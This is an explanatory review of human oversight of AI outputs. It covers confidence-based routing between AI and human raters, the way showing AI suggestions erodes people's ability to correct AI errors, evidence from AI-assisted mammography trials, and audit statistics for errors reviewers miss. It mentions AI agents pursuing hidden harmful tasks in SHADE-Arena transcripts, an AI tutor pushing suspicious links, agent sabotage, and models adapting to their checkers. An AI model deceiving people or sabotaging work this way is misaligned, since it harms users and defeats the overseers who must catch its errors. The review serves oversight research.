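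The researchers set aside one collection of 300 questions because the AI answered almost all of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing thresholds and tested the routers on the other 952. They tried three rules:

- Defer when the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
- Defer when the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the people's is above another.
- Defer when the AI's confidence is below a threshold and also no higher than the people's.

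The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority of the raters was right on 49.9%. The second and third rules both reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI of 0.4 percentage points, or four items (three factual questions and one science question). On all three collections of deception transcripts, both rules did exactly as well as the AI alone. The study was too small to confirm such a gain, since a study like this would detect a true effect of that size only about 5% of the time.

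The correction opportunity, where people were right and the AI was wrong, was 8.9% of all items. The AI was wrong on 31% of items, so people were right on roughly 29% of its errors. The overruling risk, where the AI was right and people were wrong, was about 28% of all items, calculated from the accuracies. When only one side was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, and a router had to identify the cases where it was the people.

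The AI's confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones on the deception transcripts. A common score for this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On a sample of 191 items from eight of the collections, the best measure of the AI's confidence scored 0.81. On the 306 deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures, and all scored close to 0.5.

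The 0.81 probably overstates how useful confidence would be in practice. A score can do well across a mixture of tasks just by being lower on the harder ones, which does not help a router choose between two cases from the same task. The deception result is also limited because it came mainly from SHADE-Arena, a collection of transcripts in which an AI agent does an ordinary job and may also be pursuing a harmful hidden one. GPT-5-mini was highly confident on these, but its answers did not match about 40% of the labels.

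Some of those disagreements may be errors in the labels. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its hidden job, so an agent that tried and failed counted as innocent. Shi and colleagues, who used the same collection, describe a transcript in which the agent leaked data just as the AI reviewer said, but the reviewer was marked wrong. So the AI's confidence was justified for at least some of these transcripts.

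### Two suggestions, or a list of smaller questions

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of assisting raters on the items where the AI's confidence was lowest. The test set contained 122 of these items. In one, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, on items the AI got wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

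Raters' accuracy on the AI's errors did not fall here as it did among the fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdicts. One reason may be that the second suggestion was sometimes correct when the first was not. Raters still tended to follow the AI. When its main answer was wrong, they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and when they did, they were right only 22% of the time.

The other kind of assistance divided each item into smaller questions. The AI answered those it was confident about, a person answered the others, and the AI combined the results. This worked best when the smaller questions could be answered separately. On factual questions that required several searches, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, although there were only 20 such questions.

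The method gave the wrong final answer on all 17 deception items. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a suspicious link during a conversation about gardening. The system split the case into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover. It didn't include a question about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the person had no opportunity to say so. This kind of failure is serious for oversight because the AI that decides which questions a person sees can leave out the important one without intending to deceive.

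### Judging the behaviour of AI systems

Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to AI oversight. Their 3,957 items came from eight collections. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. In all, 416 people from Prolific gave 35,613 judgements. The human answer to each item was the most common answer from three raters. The AI answers came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

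People working alone were right on 62.5% of the items. The other main results, in percent, were as follows.

| | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Correction opportunity | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Overruling risk | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Accuracy with a perfect router | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong, unassisted | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong, with assistance | 20.6 | 21.8 |

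A perfect router would have gained about 13 points, much more than in the study by Xu and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues included only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because combining two sources gains little if one is nearly always right. They excluded one test of whether a monitor can spot hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8%. The 13 points therefore don't estimate what people could add to an ordinary oversight workload.

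People's errors overlapped with each model's, but less than the two models' errors did with each other. The correlation was 0.41 between people and each model and 0.60 between the models, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. If people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the correction opportunity would have been about 22% instead of 12.7%. In seven of the eight collections, people were still right on more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini was, despite being less accurate overall. Perfectly choosing between a model's answer and people's would have given the right answer on 78–79% of held-out items, compared with 75% for perfectly choosing between the two models' answers.

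A reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many of another judge's mistakes it can correct, which matters when considering whether a second AI could replace the human reviewer. On robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people rightly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only 2 that people accepted. Among safe instructions, Sonnet rightly accepted 15 that people refused, and people rightly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. People were more cautious, which made them more accurate than Sonnet on unsafe tasks but less accurate on safe ones.

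The routers captured little of this opportunity. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, rescaling method and pairing of people with a model. On average, the routed system scored 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better, even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results. But when all 3,163 held-out items counted equally, a simple rule that follows whichever side is more consistent raised accuracy slightly, from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%.

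Shi and colleagues also tried a router that assigns questions based on their content instead of on confidence. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people and AI tended to fail on different kinds of question. In transcripts of AI tutors, for instance, people caught attempts to coax personal information out of a user, while the AI caught suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into written instructions, which GPT-5.4-mini used to decide who should answer each new question. Averaged over the eight collections, the router scored about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped with spotting deceptive messages but made results worse on questions about culture. The patterns from the earlier study mostly did not carry over, so a developer would probably need fresh data on people's performance for each new task.

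### Assistance and the loss of human corrections

The two forms of assistance in this study resembled those of Xu and colleagues. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to avoid steering raters towards its top answer. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit.

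People's overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But their accuracy on the items the AI got wrong, which is what matters for correcting it, fell sharply. Of the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right on about 500 without assistance and about 280 with it. This loss doesn't show in the average because people became more accurate on the items the models got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

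Offering raters a list of alternative answers did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on preferred replies. The smaller questions often left people with little to do. For the questions about culture, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller ones.

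In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving inside tips, then told its manager about the tips. Raters judged whether its report was deceptive, and the reference answer was no, because the report disclosed the tips. All three unassisted raters answered correctly, while all three who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered yes, though with less confidence. A confidence router would have sent this case to a person, but that would have corrected the AI's error only if the person had not seen the AI's suggestions.

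These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. For the household robot tasks, 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgements, while 43 worked with Gemini's smaller questions, so differences between the two groups of raters, rather than the assistance, may explain the results. The analysis also groups items by whether the model was wrong when working alone, which is not always the same as whether the advice on screen was wrong. On two collections, the model working alone could search the web and the assistant could not.

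The comparison also depended on how the researchers processed the data. On the culture questions, their software at first discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none of the answers given with the help of the smaller questions. This produced most of that assistance's apparent advantage on the culture questions, and Shi and colleagues corrected it before reporting their results. The fall in accuracy where the AI was wrong is large, appears with both methods, and matches the result for fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdicts, where the groups came from a single pool. It is therefore likely to be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

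### Why confidently wrong answers escape the router

A router that relies on the AI's confidence can send an error to a person only if the AI's output shows some uncertainty, such as different answers on different runs. Repeated runs can reveal a guess, but not a mistake that the model makes every time, for example because it consistently misreads the question.

In the household robot tasks, Shi and colleagues measured consistency by agreement among five answers. They found 39 unsafe tasks on which Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and people working alone were right. The router assigned these tasks to Sonnet because people could at most match its consistency, and ties went to the AI. The same thing happened on 18 tasks with Gemini.

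Better calibration does not solve this. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, so 50 of them are wrong. The 50 wrong answers have the same confidence score as the 950 right ones. Standard recalibration methods adjust scores but keep them in the same order, so they cannot separate the two groups. They can change how the AI's score compares with a person's, but they change the scores of the right and wrong answers by the same amount.

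Raising the threshold does not help much either. If the router sent all 1,000 cases to people who are right 85% of the time, they would make 150 errors, compared with the AI's 50. A router designed to minimize errors is therefore correct, given the information available, to leave these cases to the AI. Confidently wrong answers go unreviewed even when the confidence score is well calibrated and the threshold is the best one available.

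Catching these errors requires information that the score leaves out. Shi and colleagues trained an additional component for a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads the model's question, reasoning and answer and predicts whether the answer is right. On the SHADE-Arena transcripts, the model gave five identical answers 62% of the time, and agreement among its answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.56. The trained component reached 0.67. An idealised predictor, given whether four other answers to the same question were right, reached 0.90, so whether an answer is right depends mostly on stable properties of the case, and a trained component could in principle do better than 0.67.

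The router has to predict both when the AI is wrong and whether a person would do better. A similar component trained to predict whether people would be right had an average AUROC of 0.61. Another router learned directly from records of who had been right, with only the question as input. None of the methods tested with Qwen consistently beat the better of the two sources across the eight collections.

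### What survives routing in the three studies

The table gives the main results in percent. For Shi and colleagues, it uses Sonnet, the held-out items and the simple consistency rule, except in the last column, which covers all their items. The last column is measured differently in each study. For Jain and colleagues, it covers individual raters on the deferred sentences only, while the other two figures cover all the AI's errors and use the combined answer of several raters.

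| Study | AI alone | People alone | After routing | Perfect routing | People right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7 | 80.6 | 89.3 | not reported | 61.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9 | 49.9 | 69.3 | about 78 | about 29 |
| Shi and colleagues | 67.0 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 79.1 | 36.7 |

Routing without assistance gained between 0.4 and 1.6 points. The fact-checker gained the most, even though its AI was the most accurate. The AI's confidence was well calibrated on a single kind of task, and the router could find a group of cases on which people were clearly better than the AI. In the studies that measured the possible gain, the routers achieved less than a tenth of it.

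Deferral might leave behind mainly errors that people cannot catch, and the results with Gemini allow a rough check. A router with a fixed threshold for the AI's confidence deferred only 54 of the 3,163 held-out items and captured 15 of the 418 corrections that people could have made. Gemini made about 1,110 errors in all, so routing hardly changed the share of errors that people could catch. Unassisted people would have been right on around 37% of the errors that remained, compared with 38% before routing.

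The pessimistic expectation about deferral does not apply to this router, because it is too weak to remove the easy errors. The expectation assumes that cases are divided well, and none of these routers came close to doing that. Having people re-solve everything Gemini kept would not have helped either, because they would have corrected about 400 errors but replaced a similar number of right answers with wrong ones.

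The studies also did not test complementary training, in which a model is trained to be strong where its raters are weak. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker on demonstrations by skilled raters, and the other two studies used existing models to answer the questions. Complementary training moved the small lymph-node model's errors away from cases that are hard for humans, but no one has tested whether it would do the same for a large model on oversight tasks. Most of the raters were also lay people. A chemist reviewing chemistry answers might correct many more errors than they did and be harder to mislead.

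For developers designing human review, the assistance results are more useful than the small gains from routing. People who can see an AI's conclusion judge differently from people who work alone, and much of what they lose is the ability to correct that AI. Showing evidence without a conclusion avoided this loss in one study, at least on fact-checking. Developers could also record a person's judgement before showing them anything from the AI, which would preserve their independent answer even if they later changed their mind. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this particularly on answers where the AI is confident but wrong, but those cases would have to be selected for human review using something other than the AI's confidence.

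## Evidence from medical screening

Breast cancer screening lets researchers count errors that nobody noticed at the time. Radiologists read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, from large numbers of women, few of whom have cancer. If the radiologists and the AI both miss a tumour, it may grow until it causes symptoms, and researchers can then re-examine the earlier image. The radiologists are specialists doing their usual work, unlike the lay raters in most of the oversight experiments. Breast screening has also been studied in randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion* names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas of image-based diagnosis with the strongest evidence that AI helps.

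### Interval cancers as delayed ground truth

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* calls their frequency a central measure of how effective a screening test is. They are useful for evaluating oversight because the later diagnosis reveals the error, without relying on the readers' opinion of their own work.

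The measure counts some cancers that no reader could have found, because the tumour was invisible or had not yet formed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland. They saw signs of cancer in 37 of the women and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

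Counting interval cancers also leaves out some real misses. A slow-growing tumour may stay hidden until the next screening finds it, and it then counts as a detection. Other tumours would never cause symptoms. Finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, can do harm by leading to needless treatment. The measure is also slow and needs very large studies. The largest trial of AI in screening enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. The 105,915 women in the trial had 175 interval cancers in total.

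### The MASAI trial

That trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), took place within Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

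1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also switch on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after reading the image without them.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

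The AI therefore determined which mammograms received a second reading, but a person still looked at every mammogram. The table combines these results with those from the follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. False alarms are recalls of women who did not have cancer.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
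|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, so the result narrowly met their standard. The trial is good evidence that reducing the readings this way did not cause many more cancers to be missed, but it does not establish that fewer were missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) describes the reduction in interval cancers as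 non-significant.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding cancers that would not have surfaced within the follow-up period. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. With 93 interval cancers in both groups, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of these extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm.

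The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Among the interval cancers, 38 were larger than 20 mm in the AI-supported group, compared with 48 in the other group. These results suggest a real benefit, although the trial was not designed to test differences that small.

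### Which mammograms lost a reader

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported results by risk score for roughly the first 40,000 women whose screening images were read with AI support.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
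| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

MASAI saved readings on mammograms that almost never show cancer. The suspicious ones, where a decision is hardest and matters most, still had two readers. Giving the AI the cases people find hard would be nearly the opposite approach, so MASAI's good results are little evidence of how well that would work.

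Other schemes also leave low-risk images unread by radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which radiologists would read only the scans that the AI rated as high-risk. In the simulation, this cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The 2.7% covers only cancers that radiologists had found, so it doesn't measure how many the AI and the radiologists would both miss.

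ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested having AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. AI and one radiologist detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The replacement removes one human reading from every mammogram, hard or easy, but a radiologist still reads each one.

### PRAIM: alerts after the reader has decided

The largest study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites and kept both human readers (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Radiologists could read each mammogram with or without AI, and a mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used AI.

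The AI tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist. It also picked out the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, but alerted the radiologist to one of these only if they had judged it normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then reconsider. Radiologists therefore had a chance to form an independent view of the suspicious images before seeing the AI's assessment.

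After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used AI and 5.7 when they did not, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though a second person read each mammogram and might have found some. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts. PRAIM's published results do not include interval cancers.

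The comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the normal-tagged images in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the group without AI. The researchers noticed this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it. Their checks suggest the correction worked, but randomisation would have avoided the problem.

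They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Compared with standard reading, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would have been 16.7% higher instead of 17.6%. The 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found on normal-tagged mammograms would have been missed.

### CoDoC and full deferral

A deferral system accepts that price and lets the AI decide some cases alone. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed it as an addition to diagnostic AI systems that hospitals cannot retrain. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score:

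1. Researchers collect past cases for which they have the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.
2. They estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. They smooth these estimates because the data contain few cancers.
3. The system defers a new case if its score falls in a range where clinicians do better.

This is the optimal rule for routing, except that it uses a single number, the confidence score, in place of everything known about the case. In a test on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while finding as many cancers, and reduced human reading by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it improved results with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule using the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

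The ground truth for the British women included every cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, including those the original readers had missed. Double reading found 67.6% of the 414 cancers. CoDoC found 71.0% when the researchers set it to favour detection, and missed about 120. Some of these would have been invisible at screening.

CoDoC's results are based on decisions that clinicians had already made as part of their normal workload. In practice, clinicians would receive only the deferred cases and might read those differently. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. Later work has extended the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early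 stages. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for radiologists by 74–92%. This is much closer to complementarity in Wilder and colleagues' sense than anything in the large breast screening studies, where at least one person read every image.

### Would readers have caught the AI's misses?

To answer this for mammograms, we need to know how the AI scores the cancers radiologists find and the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports both sets of scores for Norwegian women. The older version of the AI, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%.

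Applying these percentages to the cancers in MASAI's standard-reading group gives a rough estimate of how the misses overlap. In the table, any score below 10 counts as a miss by the AI.

| AI version | Cancers the AI missed | Radiologists found at screening | Surfaced later | Share radiologists found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 85 | 34 | 51 | 40% |
| Newer | 69 | 17 | 52 | 25% |

Radiologists found about 84% of the cancers that the older version scored 10. They were much less likely to find a cancer that the AI had missed. The upgrade halved the number of AI misses that radiologists would have caught but didn't change the number of cancers that both missed, so the share of the AI's misses that radiologists caught fell from 40% to 25%. The pessimistic expectation predicts this pattern, which arose here without anyone training the AI to complement radiologists.

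The estimate combines two countries and assumes that both versions give the top score to a similar share of mammograms. It also counts cancers that nobody could have seen. If only 31% of the interval cancers were visible, as in the Swiss study, radiologists would have found about 68% of the visible cancers that the older version missed and 52% of those that the newer one missed. The catch rate still falls, but readers look far more useful than in the original estimate. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is now running the AI on the standard-reading group's mammograms and reviewing which interval cancers were visible, which should allow a direct count.

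The overlap between human and AI errors varies between tasks. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares an AI with one emergency physician on chest X-rays, using CT scans as the ground truth. Both found the same 45% of the abnormalities, only one of them found another 45%, and both missed the remaining 10%. If each missed about a third, independent errors would produce roughly this overlap. A physician like this one could catch many of the AI's misses, provided the physician judged the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer. But acting whenever either raised a concern would have lowered specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, from 97% for the AI alone to 90%.

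Another reading of a mammogram cannot find a cancer that is invisible on it, but a different test can. The ScreenTrustMRI trial used AI to select women with negative mammograms for an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women the AI rated as high-risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had the scan.

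### What AI does to the people reading

MASAI's designers expected the AI's scores to influence radiologists and tried to use that influence. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is very unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is fairly likely. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, so they did not simply obey the AI. Lång and colleagues nevertheless warned that radiologists might come to rely on AI too much if studies showed it to be safe.

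Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, distinguish misuse, relying on AI too much, from disuse, relying on it too little. PRAIM's data can be used to look for misuse because the AI also classified the control group's mammograms without showing anyone the result. Readers found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged "normal" when they could see the tag, and 25 among 107,164 when they could not. At the second rate, readers in the AI group would have found about 36.

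Automation bias could explain this gap. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, although some of that difference must be because the tagged images were easier. But inattentive reading is not an obvious explanation, because readers who could see the tag recalled slightly more of these women (1.2%) than readers who could not (1.1%), and the gap appeared after the recall, when doctors took fewer biopsies. Chance is also a serious possibility because the numbers are small, and radiologists had chosen which images to read with AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

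Even without AI, radiologists can miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12%. The most likely explanation is that people need stronger evidence before reporting something they seldom see, though the radiologists may have concentrated harder in a session that was plainly an experiment.

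Sorting cases by risk changes how common cancer is in each group. Before sorting, MASAI's radiologists found about one cancer in every 200 women. Among mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, they found one in 5,000, so a radiologist who read 5,000 of these a year would typically find one cancer. Among those with a score of 10, they found one in 14. Sorting may therefore help radiologists detect cancers that the AI suspects, but make them more likely to overlook those it has missed. MASAI's overall results combine both effects, which cannot be separated.

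People may also lose skill after they start working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

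A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study could not show that AI caused it. It compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. Patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed, and the centres performed more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more rushed. The study also measured how often doctors found adenomas, not how many they missed. A change over three months also does not show whether doctors had lost an ability or had only stopped looking as carefully, which they might quickly correct if AI were no longer available.

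MASAI provides a partial check on loss of skill, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. If using AI had damaged their unaided reading, the detection rate in the standard group would have fallen, making the AI look better by comparison. That rate was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial. But regular sessions without AI may have protected the radiologists' skill, and a clinic that always used AI would not have that protection.

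### From mammograms to AI oversight

Rarity probably has the same effect on people who review the work of AI systems. A reviewer who sees one serious error in 5,000 outputs has the same problem as a radiologist reading low-risk mammograms, and usually has less training. Developers who use an AI monitor to sort outputs by risk should therefore expect people to be worst at noticing errors in the outputs that the monitor rates as safe. Developers could also easily copy the radiologists' regular sessions without AI, which would keep reviewers in practice and reveal any decline in their unaided accuracy.

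MASAI's reassuring result is harder to apply to reviewing work that an AI produces. It depended on an AI whose low scores were almost always right and on a person looking at every image. AI systems can produce far more work than people can read even once, so developers would have to accept some of it without any human reading, as CoDoC does with some images. The AI in these trials also judged images it had not produced, whereas someone reviewing an AI's code or research sees work, and often an explanation, from the same system whose errors they are supposed to find.

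Unlike a tumour, a model trained on approval may also adapt to the people checking it, so a catch rate measured last year could be out of date. A missed cancer often causes symptoms within a few years, and a biopsy then confirms it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on AI safety may lack such timely correction.

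## How to estimate the errors that reviewers miss

An outdated catch rate can make a system look safer than it is. In the 1,000-case example, reviewers caught 48 errors when the ordinary AI answered every case, and 6 after the developer switched to the complementary AI and added a router. An evaluator who still assumes the old catch rate of 60% will infer that the new system made 10 errors and that reviewers missed 4. It actually made 20, and reviewers missed 14.

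The number of catches is the number of errors multiplied by the catch rate, so you cannot work out either from the catches alone. If reviewers still caught 60% of errors, a fall from 48 catches to 6 would mean that errors had dropped from 80 to 10. If the AI still made 80 errors, the same fall would mean that reviewers now caught only 7.5% of them and missed 74. In the example, errors fell from 80 to 20 and the catch rate fell from 60% to 30%.

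A mistake in estimating the catch rate matters more when the rate is low. Reviewers who caught six errors missed 14 others if their catch rate was 30%, but 54 if it was 10%. Evaluators therefore need evidence about the errors reviewers did not catch.

### Random audits

The most direct method is to pick kept cases at random and have a stronger source judge them, such as a specialist with unlimited time. If the AI is wrong on a share p of the cases and the auditor checks n of them, the standard error of the estimated error rate is

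√(p(1 − p)/n).

With an error rate of 10% and 200 audits, the standard error of the estimated error rate is about 2 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 6% and 14%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many audits. The estimate of the catch rate is less precise because it is based only on the cases where the AI was wrong. Two hundred audits would find about 20 errors, and if reviewers had caught 30% of them, the standard error of the catch rate would be about 10 percentage points.

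*PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, on numbers that AI systems had written into draft documents. It drew 300 of the 1,192 numbers at random before anyone looked at what the checkers had flagged, so the sample did not depend on which errors were easy to notice. Two AI auditors working from the raw data agreed that 13 numbers were wrong and disagreed about 9 others, which puts the error rate between 4% and 7%. A human checker who recomputed numbers from the same raw files passed 6 of the 13 agreed errors, 3 of them after accepting notes in a results file as evidence.

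The audit must include answers that nobody had reason to doubt. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four language models search 15,600 company annual reports for numerical limits that lenders impose on borrowers, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. A common way to save reviewers' time is to accept any answer on which several models agree. That rule would have accepted about 89% of the answers unread. Gun then had two stronger models read a sample of the reports in full. Of the reports in which all four models found no limit, about 5% did contain one. All 16 misses in the main sample came from something the four models shared, such as the rules for selecting the passages they read.

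Random audits work poorly when errors are rare. After 200 audits with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that AI agents on its most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If one in a million contained sabotage, that would be 50 to 100 a week, and a random sample of 200 transcripts would almost certainly include none of them. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week from the roughly 100,000 that its AI monitors flag, so these reviews cannot show what the monitors failed to flag.

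### Auditing more of the hard cases

If missed errors are more common on human-hard cases, an evaluator can audit more of those cases and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose group j makes up a share W_j of all cases, and the auditor finds k_j errors among the n_j cases audited from it. The estimated error rate is

Σ W_j · (k_j / n_j).

In the 1,000-case example, an auditor who checks 100 easy and 100 hard answers from the ordinary AI will find about 5 errors among the easy ones and 20 among the hard ones. The raw rate of 12.5% is too high because hard cases make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the workload. The formula gives the correct rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

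The extra effort on hard cases helps most when the aim is to count missed errors. Wrong answers pass review on 0.5% of the easy cases and 14% of the hard ones, or 3.2% overall. With 100 audits in each group, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.9 percentage points. Simple random sampling would need nearly 400 audits, instead of 200, for the same standard error.

Finding the hard cases requires unaided human answers, which evaluators often lack. They can instead group cases by the AI's confidence and audit a sample from each group. This works even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the audits measure each group's error rate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated such audits on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions. With 200 labels divided equally among the confidence groups, the estimate of accuracy was typically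 off by 4.6 points, because many of the labels went to groups that contained few answers. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from simple random sampling.

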